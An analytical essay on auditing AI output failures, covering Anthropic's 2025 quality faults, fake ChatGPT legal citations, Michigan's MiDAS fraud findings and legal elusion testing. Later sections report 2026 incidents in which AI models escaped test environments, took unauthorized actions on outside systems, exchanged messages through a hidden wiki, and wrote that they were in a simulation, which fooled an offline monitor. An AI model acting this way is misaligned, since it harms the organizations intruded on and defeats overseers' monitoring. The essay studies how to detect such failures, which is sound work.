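Users noticed the faults first, and by late August developers were sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic found the earliest reports about the routing fault hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints, and began investigating only when reports became more frequent and persistent. The corrupted output was easier to spot because a user might see Thai characters in the middle of an English answer. Anthropic first observed the token-selection fault in Haiku 3.5, then recognized it in user reports about Opus 3. It never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4, but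 reversed the change there as a precaution.

Complaints were a poor guide to when the routing fault began. The fault was 24 days old when they rose sharply on August 29, the day a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made it worse. Anthropic didn't immediately connect the complaints with that change.

The published scope of the faults grew as the investigation went on, as it had in the peanut recall. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quoted an early notice that covered only 56.5 hours of trouble with Opus 4.1, from August 25 to 28. On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added faults in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 and moved the earliest start date back to August 5. Three days later, the page added Opus 3.

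The compiler bug behind the token-selection fault was older than any of these dates. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem, which also happened to hide the bug. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The removal date is the one that matters for tracing bad outputs, even though the bug already existed.

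### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic's evaluations do roughly the same job as a laboratory's controls. Engineers give the model a set of questions and compare its score with what they expect. Anthropic said these evaluations were too noisy and missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

A rare fault can lower a test score by less than the score normally varies by chance. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 500 questions right. Chance alone moves the score by about 1.8 percentage points (one standard deviation). If 0.8% of the questions went to the wrong server and the model failed all of them, the score would fall by 0.64 points. If 16% went to the wrong server and one in ten of the correct answers to those questions became wrong, the score would fall by about 1.3 points.

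The routing fault also depended on how live traffic moved between servers. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems to catch such errors, which suggests that its earlier evaluations didn't follow the same route as users' requests. It also added a test for unexpected characters to detect corrupted output. The token-selection fault was harder to test for because it depended on details such as how many requests the server handled together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

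InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one piece of code against a known answer. The criticism is reasonable because a unit test can check directly whether the code keeps the most probable token, without having to detect a small fall in an average score. The test would still need to cover the conditions that triggered the bug.

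In a similar case in spring 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its coding tool to three changes made on March 4, March 26 and April 16. At first, neither evaluations nor staff's own use reproduced the problems. One change was an instruction to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Once they had a list of changes, they could test each one directly instead of searching old conversations for the date a fault began.

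### From requests to users

At first, the routing fault affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. Yet about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong server. These figures are compatible because one person sends many requests. If each request has an independent chance *p* of going wrong, the chance that a user with *n* requests has at least one bad one is:

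1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1%, a user with 50 requests has a 39% chance of being affected at least once. Likewise, if 1% of the hospital's summaries were bad, a doctor who received 200 would have an 87% chance of getting at least one bad summary. Patients with many hospital stays would also be more likely to have a bad summary than patients with one stay.

Claude's requests weren't independent, because the routing was *sticky*. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the exchange were likely to go there too. Suppose again that 1% of all requests go wrong and each user sends 50, but that requests now travel in groups that always share a server:

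| Requests in each group | Chance that a user is hit | Average bad requests per affected user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 39% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 10.2 |
| 50 | 1% | 50 |

Sticky routing concentrates the same number of misrouted requests on fewer people, so each person is affected much more. Anthropic acknowledged that this made the problem worse for some users, but it didn't publish how many misrouted messages each affected user had. The 30% therefore includes both people with one such message and people whose whole afternoon of work went to the wrong server.

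The share of misrouted requests also varied by how people reached the model. On Amazon Bedrock, a service through which other companies use Claude, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Vertex AI, Google's equivalent, it stayed below 0.0004%. A Vertex AI customer who applied the 16% figure to its own outputs would have overestimated its exposure at least 40,000-fold.

### Exposure and damage

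These percentages measure *exposure*, the share of requests or users that the fault reached. An organization can count exposure exactly if its logs record which server handled each request, but it can't use the same method to count *damage*, the outputs that the fault made worse. Anthropic described the misrouted messages as receiving degraded responses, but a server set up for long inputs may still have answered many short questions well.

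A search for Thai characters in answers to English questions would find part of the corrupted output. A search can't find a slightly worse choice of words, so someone has to judge the answer itself. Anthropic's privacy controls limited that kind of checking by restricting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

An organization may need to disclose that people were exposed to a fault before it can measure the harm. PJLA's *ISO/IEC 15189:2022 Working Document* (2023), an accreditor's checklist, includes telling patients, where appropriate, about incidents that "resulted or could have resulted in patient harm".

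The hospital could estimate the damage by comparing exposed summaries with similar ones that the fault didn't reach. Suppose it finds from its logs that 20,000 summaries passed through a faulty server. Reviewers check 300 exposed summaries and 300 unexposed ones without knowing which group each came from, and find 12 bad summaries in the first group and 3 in the second. The rates are 4% and 1%, so the fault probably added about 600 bad summaries, with a 95% interval from roughly 100 to 1,100. The exposed group would contain about 800 bad summaries in total, because about 200 would have been bad anyway. The hospital can use the estimate of 600 to judge how much harm the server did, but it has to look for all of the roughly 800 bad summaries, whatever caused them.

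## Complete reviews: a law firm's citations and Michigan's fraud findings

The hospital needs a complete review to find every patient it has to warn. An Alabama law firm and the state of Michigan each did one. The firm found no further errors. Michigan found tens of thousands of wrong decisions, more than half of them outside the boundary it first chose.

### Five false citations

In May 2025, lawyers at Butler Snow filed two motions in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's lawsuit in which the firm was defending the former head of Alabama's prison system. The motions contained five false citations. According to the *Sanctions Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, partner Matthew Reeves asked ChatGPT for cases to support two routine points and added the results without looking them up. William Cranford, who had drafted the motions, checked Reeves's changes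 only for grammar and typing errors before filing.

The prisoner's lawyers reported the false citations on May 15. Judge Anna Manasco searched for the cases, couldn't find them, and ordered the lawyers to a hearing on May 21. Before the hearing, the firm checked its other filings in the lawsuit and nine filings from three other cases, and found nothing similar. Nine clean filings are very weak evidence, because even if the firm had picked them at random, up to 28% of the lawyers' filings could have contained false citations.

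William Lunsford, who led the practice group, instead told the court from his own experience that in more than ten years he had never known Reeves to add any other citation without validating it. The judge called this "a big statement about ten years of work-product", because Lunsford had not described any process that would have alerted him to an unvalidated citation.

After the hearing, the firm widened its search to every filing since April 1, 2023, in Alabama's federal courts and the federal appeals court above them, on which any of five lawyers appeared (Butler Snow, 2025). Four were the firm's lawyers in the case, and the fifth was a colleague whose name Cranford had put on one motion by mistake. The start date was when those four had joined the firm. The firm counted a citation as false if the source didn't exist or if AI appeared to have invented the legal point attached to it.

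That boundary contained 52 dockets (a docket is a court's file for one case), 40 of which had citations that needed checking. Butler Snow's lawyers checked every citation in those 40 and found no more fakes. The firm also paid another law firm, Morgan Lewis, to check the same dockets by its own methods. A team including 28 Morgan Lewis lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and also found no more fakes. On June 2, Butler Snow told the court that the false citations were "an isolated event".

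### Inside the boundary

This result has no sampling error because the reviewers checked everything inside the boundary, but they could still have missed problems in what they read. A citation to a nonexistent case is easy to catch because a lawyer can look it up in a legal database, and all five known fakes would have failed that test. A real case that doesn't support the point is harder to catch because somebody has to read it and decide. Butler Snow's definition also excluded likely human errors, which gave its reviewers room to excuse a doubtful citation. Morgan Lewis reported no citations to real sources that were irrelevant to the point.

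A second review helps most when the two teams tend to miss different things. Suppose each team misses 10% of false citations. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both. Now suppose four in five false citations are easy and both teams catch all of them, while each team independently misses half of the hard ones. Each team still misses 10% overall, but 5% get past both.

The two teams also worked from the same list, so if Butler Snow was wrong to set aside one of the other 12 dockets, Morgan Lewis wouldn't have caught the mistake. A second team should get the full list of outputs, including those the first team thought it could skip.

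The reviews reassured the judge that she didn't need to suspend the lawyers from practice in the Northern District of Alabama to protect other cases there. That was sensible, since the reviews covered all of the lawyers' filings in that district since April 2023. She also released the firm without a sanction, citing its earlier warnings to staff and its response. But she publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

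### Outside the boundary

Auditors need a high degree of certainty before they call an error a one-off. Butler Snow probably reached it for these five lawyers in these courts, but it offered little evidence about anything else. Lunsford had a hearing in a federal trial court in Georgia the day after the one in Alabama, and any filings he made there were outside the boundary. So were filings in state courts and almost all the work of the firm's other lawyers. (A headline that Butler Snow cited in its own filing put the firm at over 350 lawyers.)

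The firm chose the 330 filings by who had signed them, not at random. If they had been a random sample of the firm's work, the upper bound on the share of its filings with false citations would be 0.9%. The rate elsewhere could be lower, since this group included the one lawyer known to have used ChatGPT in this way. It could also be higher if lawyers in another office used AI more often and checked it less.

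The clean result also reflects how rarely these lawyers filed unchecked AI citations, rather than how risky such citations are. By his own account, Reeves relied on unchecked ChatGPT citations in two filings, and both contained fakes. Anyone else at the firm who did the same would have run a serious risk of filing fakes too.

Similar AI errors in Mississippi appeared in two federal districts. Law360's *Miss. Judge Declines New Sanctions Over AI Citations* reports that sanctions for AI misuse in the northern district were enough to cover separate AI errors in another case in the southern district. A review limited to the northern district would have missed the southern errors.

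Judge Manasco found a way to prompt checks beyond the review's boundary with little effort. She ordered the three lawyers to send her decision to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every pending case, state or federal, so that the recipients could decide whether to check for themselves. Butler Snow could also have drawn a random sample of filings by its other lawyers. About 300 filings with no false citations would have supported a claim that no more than 1% of those lawyers' filings contained any.

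### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to look for fraud by people who had received benefits. MiDAS followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, but it produced decisions in bulk, as an AI system can. Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) shows that the case still comes up in arguments about the state's newer systems.

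The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* describes the process. When MiDAS found a mismatch between an employer's records and a person's claim, it sent the person a questionnaire. Anyone who failed to reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, was automatically found guilty of fraud. So was anyone who ticked certain answers, even if they also said they hadn't meant to mislead. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. If nobody appealed within 30 days, it could take the money from tax refunds and wages.

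Many of the mismatches weren't real. The agency often took a person's wages for a three-month quarter and spread them evenly over its weeks. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March would seem to have hidden March earnings. One woman, Khadija Cole, had supposedly earned exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The following February, a state audit reported that only 8% of appeals had ended with the fraud finding upheld (Open Minds, *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, pressed for a review of past cases. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the governor's office thought state law prevented it from reopening cases more than a year old. Levin replied that the US Department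 of Labor thought the state could reopen those cases if it hadn't followed federal rules.

By December 2016, the agency and the Labor Department had reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of the reviewed cases, or 93%, weren't fraud.

### The people the first boundary left out

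The first review covered cases that the computer had decided alone. It left out those in which staff had played some part, presumably because a person seemed likely to have caught the worst mistakes. Levin asked for the remaining cases, and the agency agreed to review them. It published the final counts in August 2017, in State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

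| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85%, about 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44%, about 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70%, or 43,928 |

The exact total of reversals comes from SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

Investigators' findings were wrong about half as often as the computer's, but that still left about 9,900 false findings that the first review would never have reached. The federal court's opinion helps explain why human involvement did so little to prevent errors. Staff applied the same rules as the software, including the rule that silence meant fraud. Some findings attributed to staff also involved little human work. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against Kristen Mendyk, but the log had the word "batch" beside decisions, which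 meant that the computer had acted. Those decisions took seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

Wage averaging also affected both groups. It accounted for 72% of the reversals among cases with staff involvement, according to State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a report from halfway through the second review. The agency had limited its first review according to who made the decision, but the error came from a rule that everyone used. The hospital would repeat this mistake if it checked only the summaries that doctors signed without editing.

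Even the computer-only group grew, from 22,427 cases in the first review to 40,195. The agency didn't explain the increase in its announcement. If the original 22,427 are all among the 40,195, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest. In total, it reversed about 23,000 findings that the first review hadn't covered, more than it had reversed in that review.

Extending the first result to everyone would instead have overestimated the number of false findings. At 93%, the 62,784 cases would have contained about 58,400, roughly 14,500 too many.

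A random sample of ten investigator cases would have exposed the problem with the boundary. At a reversal rate of 44%, the chance that none would be reversed is about 0.3%. The agency could have checked ten cases in a few days in 2016, before deciding that it had finished.

MiDAS made its findings between 2013 and 2015, but some of the claims involved dated back to 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. Anyone who searched by the date of the benefits instead of the date of the finding could also have missed years of cases.

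### What a reversal meant

The agency said that in most of the reversals, people had received benefits they weren't due but hadn't intended fraud. "93% wrong" therefore fairly describes the fraud findings but not the overpayments.

The reversal rate also depended on who had the burden of proof. The Labor Department had disallowed wage averaging, so reviewers reversed fraud findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied week-by-week wages, which many employers didn't do. Under the agency's old rule, the same reviewers with the same files would have upheld many of these findings. The change to the definition of a defect was probably the most useful outside contribution, more so than any extra reviewers.

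Reviewers could also wrongly uphold a finding. Michelle Davison won an appeal in May 2017, after the agency had reviewed her case.

### Who asked for the reviews and how long people waited

Outsiders prompted all of these reviews:

| Review finished | What prompted it | Who did it | Longest time from a bad output to the end of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler Snow, June 2025 | Opposing lawyers and a court order | The firm, then a second law firm | 26 days |
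| Michigan, December 2016 | A congressman | The agency, with the US Labor Department | About 3 years 2 months |
| Michigan, August 2017 | The congressman again, and a lawsuit | The agency | About 3 years 10 months |

Butler Snow's review was much smaller than Michigan's, with about 86 citations for each of Morgan Lewis's 28 lawyers, and a judge was waiting for the result. Michigan had tens of thousands of cases and spent part of the delay disputing whether it could reopen them.

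Appeals, which were supposed to protect people in the meantime, resolved only 4,955 of about 67,700 fraud findings from the period, or 7%. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), a federal appeals court pointed out that the four people still suing had the right to appeal before the state took any money. But many people accused of fraud never saw the notices, which went to old addresses or to online accounts they had stopped using.

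Even people who appealed could wait months to be cleared. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes Grant Bauserman, whom the agency accused in December 2014 and told to pay $19,910. He appealed on time and sent his evidence. The agency still took his tax refund in June 2015, and cleared him that September, almost ten months after accusing him.

The agency was slow to stop the harm while it counted the cases. It kept taking money from Mendyk until July 2016, 11 months after it had switched off the automatic findings. It mailed him a new decision in October 2016, but the letter came back undelivered. Associated Press (2017) reported that a judge did not approve a general halt to collections until January 2017, and that the state could resume them only after staff had reviewed and upheld each case. A pause in August 2015 would have been easy to reverse,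 like quarantining a bag of blood.

Compensation took longer still, and the eligibility rules again left people out. Under the settlement the State of Michigan (2023) announced, people qualified only if the computer had made the original finding and the state had first collected money from them on or after March 9, 2015. That date is six months before Bauserman sued, which matches the time limit for such claims. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the settlement covered about 3,000 people. A judge approved the $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began.

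## Anthropic's 2026 search of 481 million transcripts

Butler Snow's lawyers and Michigan's staff could open every file inside their boundary, but AI companies often have far too many records for that. In summer 2026, Anthropic had to search such records for a rare and serious failure. A misconfiguration had let Claude models reach real outside systems without permission during security tests that should have had no internet connection.

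A failure at another company prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own tests. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts. Anthropic could not have relied on complaints to prompt the search, because neither of the two affected organizations it had managed to reach had noticed the intrusion, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

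### Three searches in seven weeks

Anthropic searched *transcripts*, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did in each test run:

| Search | Records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From July 23 | 141,006 test runs | Three incidents, in six runs |
| August | A set that the first search had missed | One more incident, in one run |
| Published September 9 | About 481 million transcripts | The same four incidents |

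In its first search, Anthropic found the three incidents within a day. It notified the affected organizations on July 27 and published its report on July 30. The earliest incident in the report dated from April.

In August, staff were gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, when they found the missed set. It contained an incident from January, which no one had noticed for about seven months.

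Anthropic widened its third search to include records from model training and from tests unrelated to security. A first filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others "of similar or worse severity".

Anthropic knew about all four incidents before its largest search began. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* incorrectly reported that finding them had required that search. The search found no additional incidents, so its value depends on how reliable that negative result is.

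### The transcripts missing from the list

Anthropic went through all 141,006 runs on its first list but missed the January run because it wasn't on the list. This was an error in the sampling frame, and a larger sample from the same frame can't fix that kind of error.

Anthropic attributed the gap to the volume of transcripts and its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. It had relied on an *agentic search*, in which an AI model chooses where to look next. In July, Anthropic described the 141,006 as runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access". In September, it described them as runs "in which we believed Claude could have obtained internet access". The September wording describes a sampling frame (the runs Anthropic had identified as possibly having access) rather than the full population of runs where access was possible.

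People usually catch such an error by comparing the list with another one made for a different purpose. Anthropic did this by accident when it collected files for METR. It could also have compared its list with the records of Irregular, the outside company that built the tests in all four incidents. A complete list of Irregular's tests would have included the January run. The hospital could compare its list of AI summaries with its count of discharged patients, ward by ward. If a ward discharged 900 patients and the list has 600 summaries, someone needs to account for the other 300.

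How widely Anthropic searched also depended on what it thought had gone wrong. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which would suggest searching tests with the wrong internet settings. By September, it had concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and misread evidence that the systems they reached were real. Such behavior could appear in any run, including training, so the wider search fits the second diagnosis better.

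The search was wide but incomplete. Anthropic said that it covered "many" of the tests unrelated to security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. The institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access in one of its own tests, and the model took unauthorized actions. Anthropic's assessment of the four incidents doesn't cover this one. Including it, Claude models acted without permission on the live internet during security tests in at least five incidents.

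The quick first search was still reasonable, because the affected organizations had a security problem they didn't know about, and waiting for the complete search would have delayed the warnings by about six weeks. An organization in this position should probably do what Anthropic did, but describe its first list as provisional and start checking it at once.

### Why a random sample would have failed

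Anthropic searched all 141,006 runs and found six bad ones, or about one in 23,500. A small random sample would probably have missed all six. Four of them belonged to a single incident, and the other two incidents had one run each.

| Runs in the sample | Chance of including a bad run | Chance of including all three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.3% | Almost none |
| 3,000 | 12% | 0.004% |
| 14,100 | 47% | 0.3% |
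| 55,400 | 95% | 13% |
| 137,400 | Almost 100% | 95% |

A sample of 300 would almost certainly have contained no intrusions, and it wouldn't have helped the three organizations. By the rule of three, that result would still have been consistent with up to about 1,400 intrusions.

Reviewers would have had to read about 55,400 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one bad run. At an hour per transcript, that would take one person about 30 years of work. An hour may be too low an estimate, since the bad runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours and one of them contained 1,881 separate actions. Reviewers would have had to read nearly every transcript to have a reasonable chance of finding all three incidents.

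Sampling works much better for common faults. In the same investigation, Anthropic used an AI classifier to look for a milder problem, in which a model recognized a rule and then argued its way around it. The classifier flagged about 2% of one model's episodes late in training. A random sample of 300 of those episodes would include about six flagged ones, with only a 0.2% chance of including none.

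The hospital could face both situations at once. If 2% of its summaries misstate a follow-up date, reading 300 is enough to reveal the problem. But if only 12 of the 240,000 omit a dangerous allergy, reviewers would have to read about 53,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. They need to search for a fault that rare by looking for a sign of it, such as an allergy in the patient's record that doesn't appear in the summary.

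### What finding four known cases proves

The third search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. Missing one would have shown that the search was unreliable, but finding all four is weak evidence of high sensitivity. By the same arithmetic as for a clean sample, with missed cases in place of errors, the 95% lower confidence bound on sensitivity is only about 47%, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05.

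| Known cases, all found | Sensitivity is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The search found no new incidents, so there probably weren't many more like the first four. If its sensitivity were 47% and there were five more, it would have missed all five only about 4% of the time.

That reasoning fails if the unknown incidents were harder to find. If the search had only a 10% chance of catching each incident of some less obvious kind, it could have missed as many as 28 of them without that being surprising. Known cases are often the easier ones to find, since somebody has already found them. Anthropic also designed its third search after studying the four incidents, so it knew what signs to look for. OpenAI used what it learned from its investigation to make its AI monitors catch more of the behavior it had seen. That is a sensible way to find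 similar cases, but testing the improved monitors on the incidents that shaped them would make them look better than they are.

The four incidents also shared a supplier, a type of test and a cause. If catching one made it almost certain that the search would catch the others, they count as closer to one known case than four, and the bound falls toward 5%. Counting the seven bad runs separately would raise the bound to 65%, but four of those runs were attempts at the same test and attacked the same target.

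An organization with few known cases can create more and plant them. The hospital could copy 59 sound summaries that mention an allergy, delete the allergy from each copy and mix the copies in with the real summaries. If the search finds all 59, it probably catches at least 95% of omissions like these. The planted cases should vary as much as possible, with some allergies in scanned letters and some under a drug's brand name, because the test gives little evidence about kinds of omission that nobody planted. Anthropic could do something similar with transcripts from the simulated tests it later built to recreate parts of the incidents.

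### How a model's own account misled the reviewer

Known cases can also show why a search fails. Anthropic tested one of its *offline monitors*, an AI system that reads transcripts after the event, on the three incidents from July. It would have flagged two and probably missed the third. Two out of three is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 14%, so the reason for the miss is more informative than the score.

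In the missed transcript, the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, leaving only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Removing the reasoning isn't always better, though. In another incident, the model eventually noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it. The monitor flagged that transcript, but probably wouldn't have without the model's remarks. A careful search would therefore review each transcript twice, with and without the model's reasoning, and follow up anything that either review flags.

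Claude also did the second stage of the 481-million search, so a similar weakness could have affected it. It did find the incident that the offline monitor missed, which is reassuring. But another transcript with a more convincing excuse might have got past it. The first filter was harder to mislead in this way because it looked for web addresses rather than judging the model's intentions, though it also set aside about 472 million transcripts that Claude never reviewed. (Lawyers check such filters by sampling what they discard.)

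The hospital should take the same care with any notes that its drafting model leaves. If the model wrote that a penicillin allergy was "historical, not relevant", an AI reviewer that reads the note may accept its omission from the summary. The reviewer should first compare the summary with the patient's record without seeing the notes.

### OpenAI's growing count

OpenAI's search of its own records took longer than Anthropic's. In late September, two months after the Hugging Face disclosure, the company said its review would take months. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) cites a person briefed on the matter, who estimated that OpenAI had found about two dozen incidents by mid-September. The number was still rising as teams went through internal logs. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that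 OpenAI's public disclosure page listed 19 incidents by October 16.

The first number is an estimate of how many incidents OpenAI had found, and the second is how many it had published, so the difference doesn't mean that five incidents turned out to be false alarms. OpenAI had also notified dozens of outside parties, which is a separate count because one incident can affect several organizations. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*, reported a fourth count, the 53 user images that OpenAI's models had posted online. Anyone comparing such figures needs to know whether they refer to incidents, victims or items.

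Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. Incidents may have become less frequent after early summer, because OpenAI tightened its controls after July. But by mid-October, an incident from September had had much less time to come to light than one from May. If incidents typically take three months to surface, the count for the most recent three months will always be too low.

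Outside researchers found many of the incidents. They can see what a model left on a public website but not the company's logs, so they tend to catch different cases from the company's own staff. But the company may already have found a case that outsiders report. For example, researchers found that OpenAI's models had used a mostly abandoned German wiki to exchange messages. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying that it had considered the case similar to ones it had already shared, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting such behavior.

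In mid-September, OpenAI adopted a new disclosure policy that favors publishing incidents even when their significance is uncertain, so some of the later growth in its public list may come from broader reporting criteria. OpenAI's 19 incidents aren't comparable with Anthropic's four, because Anthropic counted only intrusions of a certain severity, while OpenAI's list includes lesser misbehavior.

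Seetharaman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged those investigating the Hugging Face breach from expanding their work to other incidents, which OpenAI denied. If their account is right, the first investigation had a frame error because someone chose to limit its scope, and better search software wouldn't have fixed it.

### An outside check

Both companies searched their own records and had reasons to hope for a low count. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. This is much better access than outsiders usually get, and it could let METR test the search as well as study the models' behavior.

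METR has since published two other pieces on Anthropic, neither of which reports on the four incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the risk report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concerns how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted from it most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions. If Anthropic redacts a METR report on the incidents in the same way, readers may learn whether METR trusts the search but not why.

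For now, the claim that no other incident was as serious as the first four depends on Anthropic's own work. METR could test it by compiling its own list of runs from server and supplier records, then planting cases that Anthropic's searchers don't know about.

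## Legal document review and the errors of the search itself

A filter like the one Anthropic ran over its 481 million transcripts leaves a huge pile that nobody reads. Lawyers have a standard test for such a pile, because they create one in most large lawsuits. American courts require each side to hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests. A company may hold millions of emails, so its lawyers run keyword searches or sorting software, read what comes up and discard the rest. In an *elusion test*, they read a random sample of the discarded documents and calculate the share that is relevant, called the *elusion rate*.

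### A low elusion rate from a poor search

FindLaw's *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* reproduces a July 2023 order from a patent dispute. Deal Genius had searched its emails with four queries and handed over 54 documents. It then read 2,397 of the 590,706 documents it had discarded and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%.

Out of 590,706 documents, 0.08% is about 490 missed, so a search that sounds nearly perfect had a sensitivity of only about 10%, if the 54 were everything the queries had found. That estimate is scaled up from just two documents. The number missed could have been anywhere from about 60 to 1,780, which puts the sensitivity between 3% and 47%.

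O2COOL then asked for another query, which found 28 documents, all relevant. Philip Favro, a lawyer whom the court had appointed to settle such disputes, doubted the elusion test partly because its sample had contained none of the 28. That is a weak reason, since the sample covered only 0.4% of the pile and had an 89% chance of containing none of them. His better reason was that the pile probably held hundreds of thousands of emails that were never within the scope of the search. Including such emails lowers the elusion rate without improving the search. The hospital would lower its own rate in the same way if its pile included patients who have no allergies.

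Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, warn lawyers that a low elusion rate does not prove high sensitivity. In one example, reviewers find 10 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 discarded ones, an elusion rate of 0.67%. But only about 2% of the whole collection is relevant, so the search's sensitivity is 67%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 83%.

### What courts accept

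To estimate sensitivity, lawyers also need to know how many relevant documents they found. In 2018, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), set out a protocol with separate samples from three piles:

| Pile | Documents sampled |
|---|---|
| Marked relevant by the review | 500 |
| Read and rejected by a human reviewer | 500 |
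| Excluded by software, so never read | 2,000 |

A lawyer who knew the case had to read all 3,000 documents without knowing which pile each came from. Scaling up the results from each sample gives estimates of how many relevant documents the review found, wrongly rejected, and never read. The estimated sensitivity is the number found divided by the total of all three. The court considered a sensitivity of 70% to 80% consistent with an adequate review, but didn't treat the figure as decisive because it also mattered whether the missed documents contained anything new.

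The use of generative AI in document review has raised the question of how much checking to require. In July 2026, a California federal court entered a protocol that the parties in *James v. Cerebras* had negotiated. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), the protocol calls for a sample of the documents the AI rejected, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points, or about 2,400 documents. It also calls for an expected elusion rate of no more than 3%.

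Six days earlier, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a judge in the same district had refused to make LinkedIn disclose elusion estimates for a generative AI tool called Relativity aiR, as Arnold & Porter's *Court declines to give generative AI review special scrutiny* (2026) explains. (Ahmadia and two of the co-authors work for Relativity.) Baker McKenzie's *United States early court approval for AI document review* (2026) adds that the court wouldn't require broader disclosure without a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced. That condition is hard to meet because the other side can't see the discarded documents.

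LinkedIn had also used 25 keyword searches to narrow the collection before the AI reviewed it. An elusion test limited to the AI's rejects would not cover the documents those searches removed. The hospital should sample from everything that any stage of its search excluded.

### The same test on AI summaries

Suppose the hospital traces the missing allergy to model versions that wrote 200,000 of its summaries. A *classifier*, software that sorts items into categories, compares each summary with the patient's record and flags 4,000 as possibly bad. Pharmacists then check a random sample from each pile:

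| Pile | Summaries | Checked | Bad | Estimated bad in the pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 400 | 240 | 2,400 |
| Not flagged | 196,000 | 1,500 | 3 | about 390 |

The classifier caught about 2,400 of 2,790 bad summaries, a sensitivity of 86%. But that estimate is based on a count of only three, and the upper bound on the number missed is about 1,000, which would lower the sensitivity to 70%.

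Either figure would probably satisfy the court in the chicken case, but the hospital shouldn't accept either, because hundreds of patients would still have a summary that omits an allergy. The 3% limit in the Cerebras protocol would be much worse here, because it would allow 5,880 missed summaries. If the search found 2,400 and missed that many, its sensitivity would be 29%.

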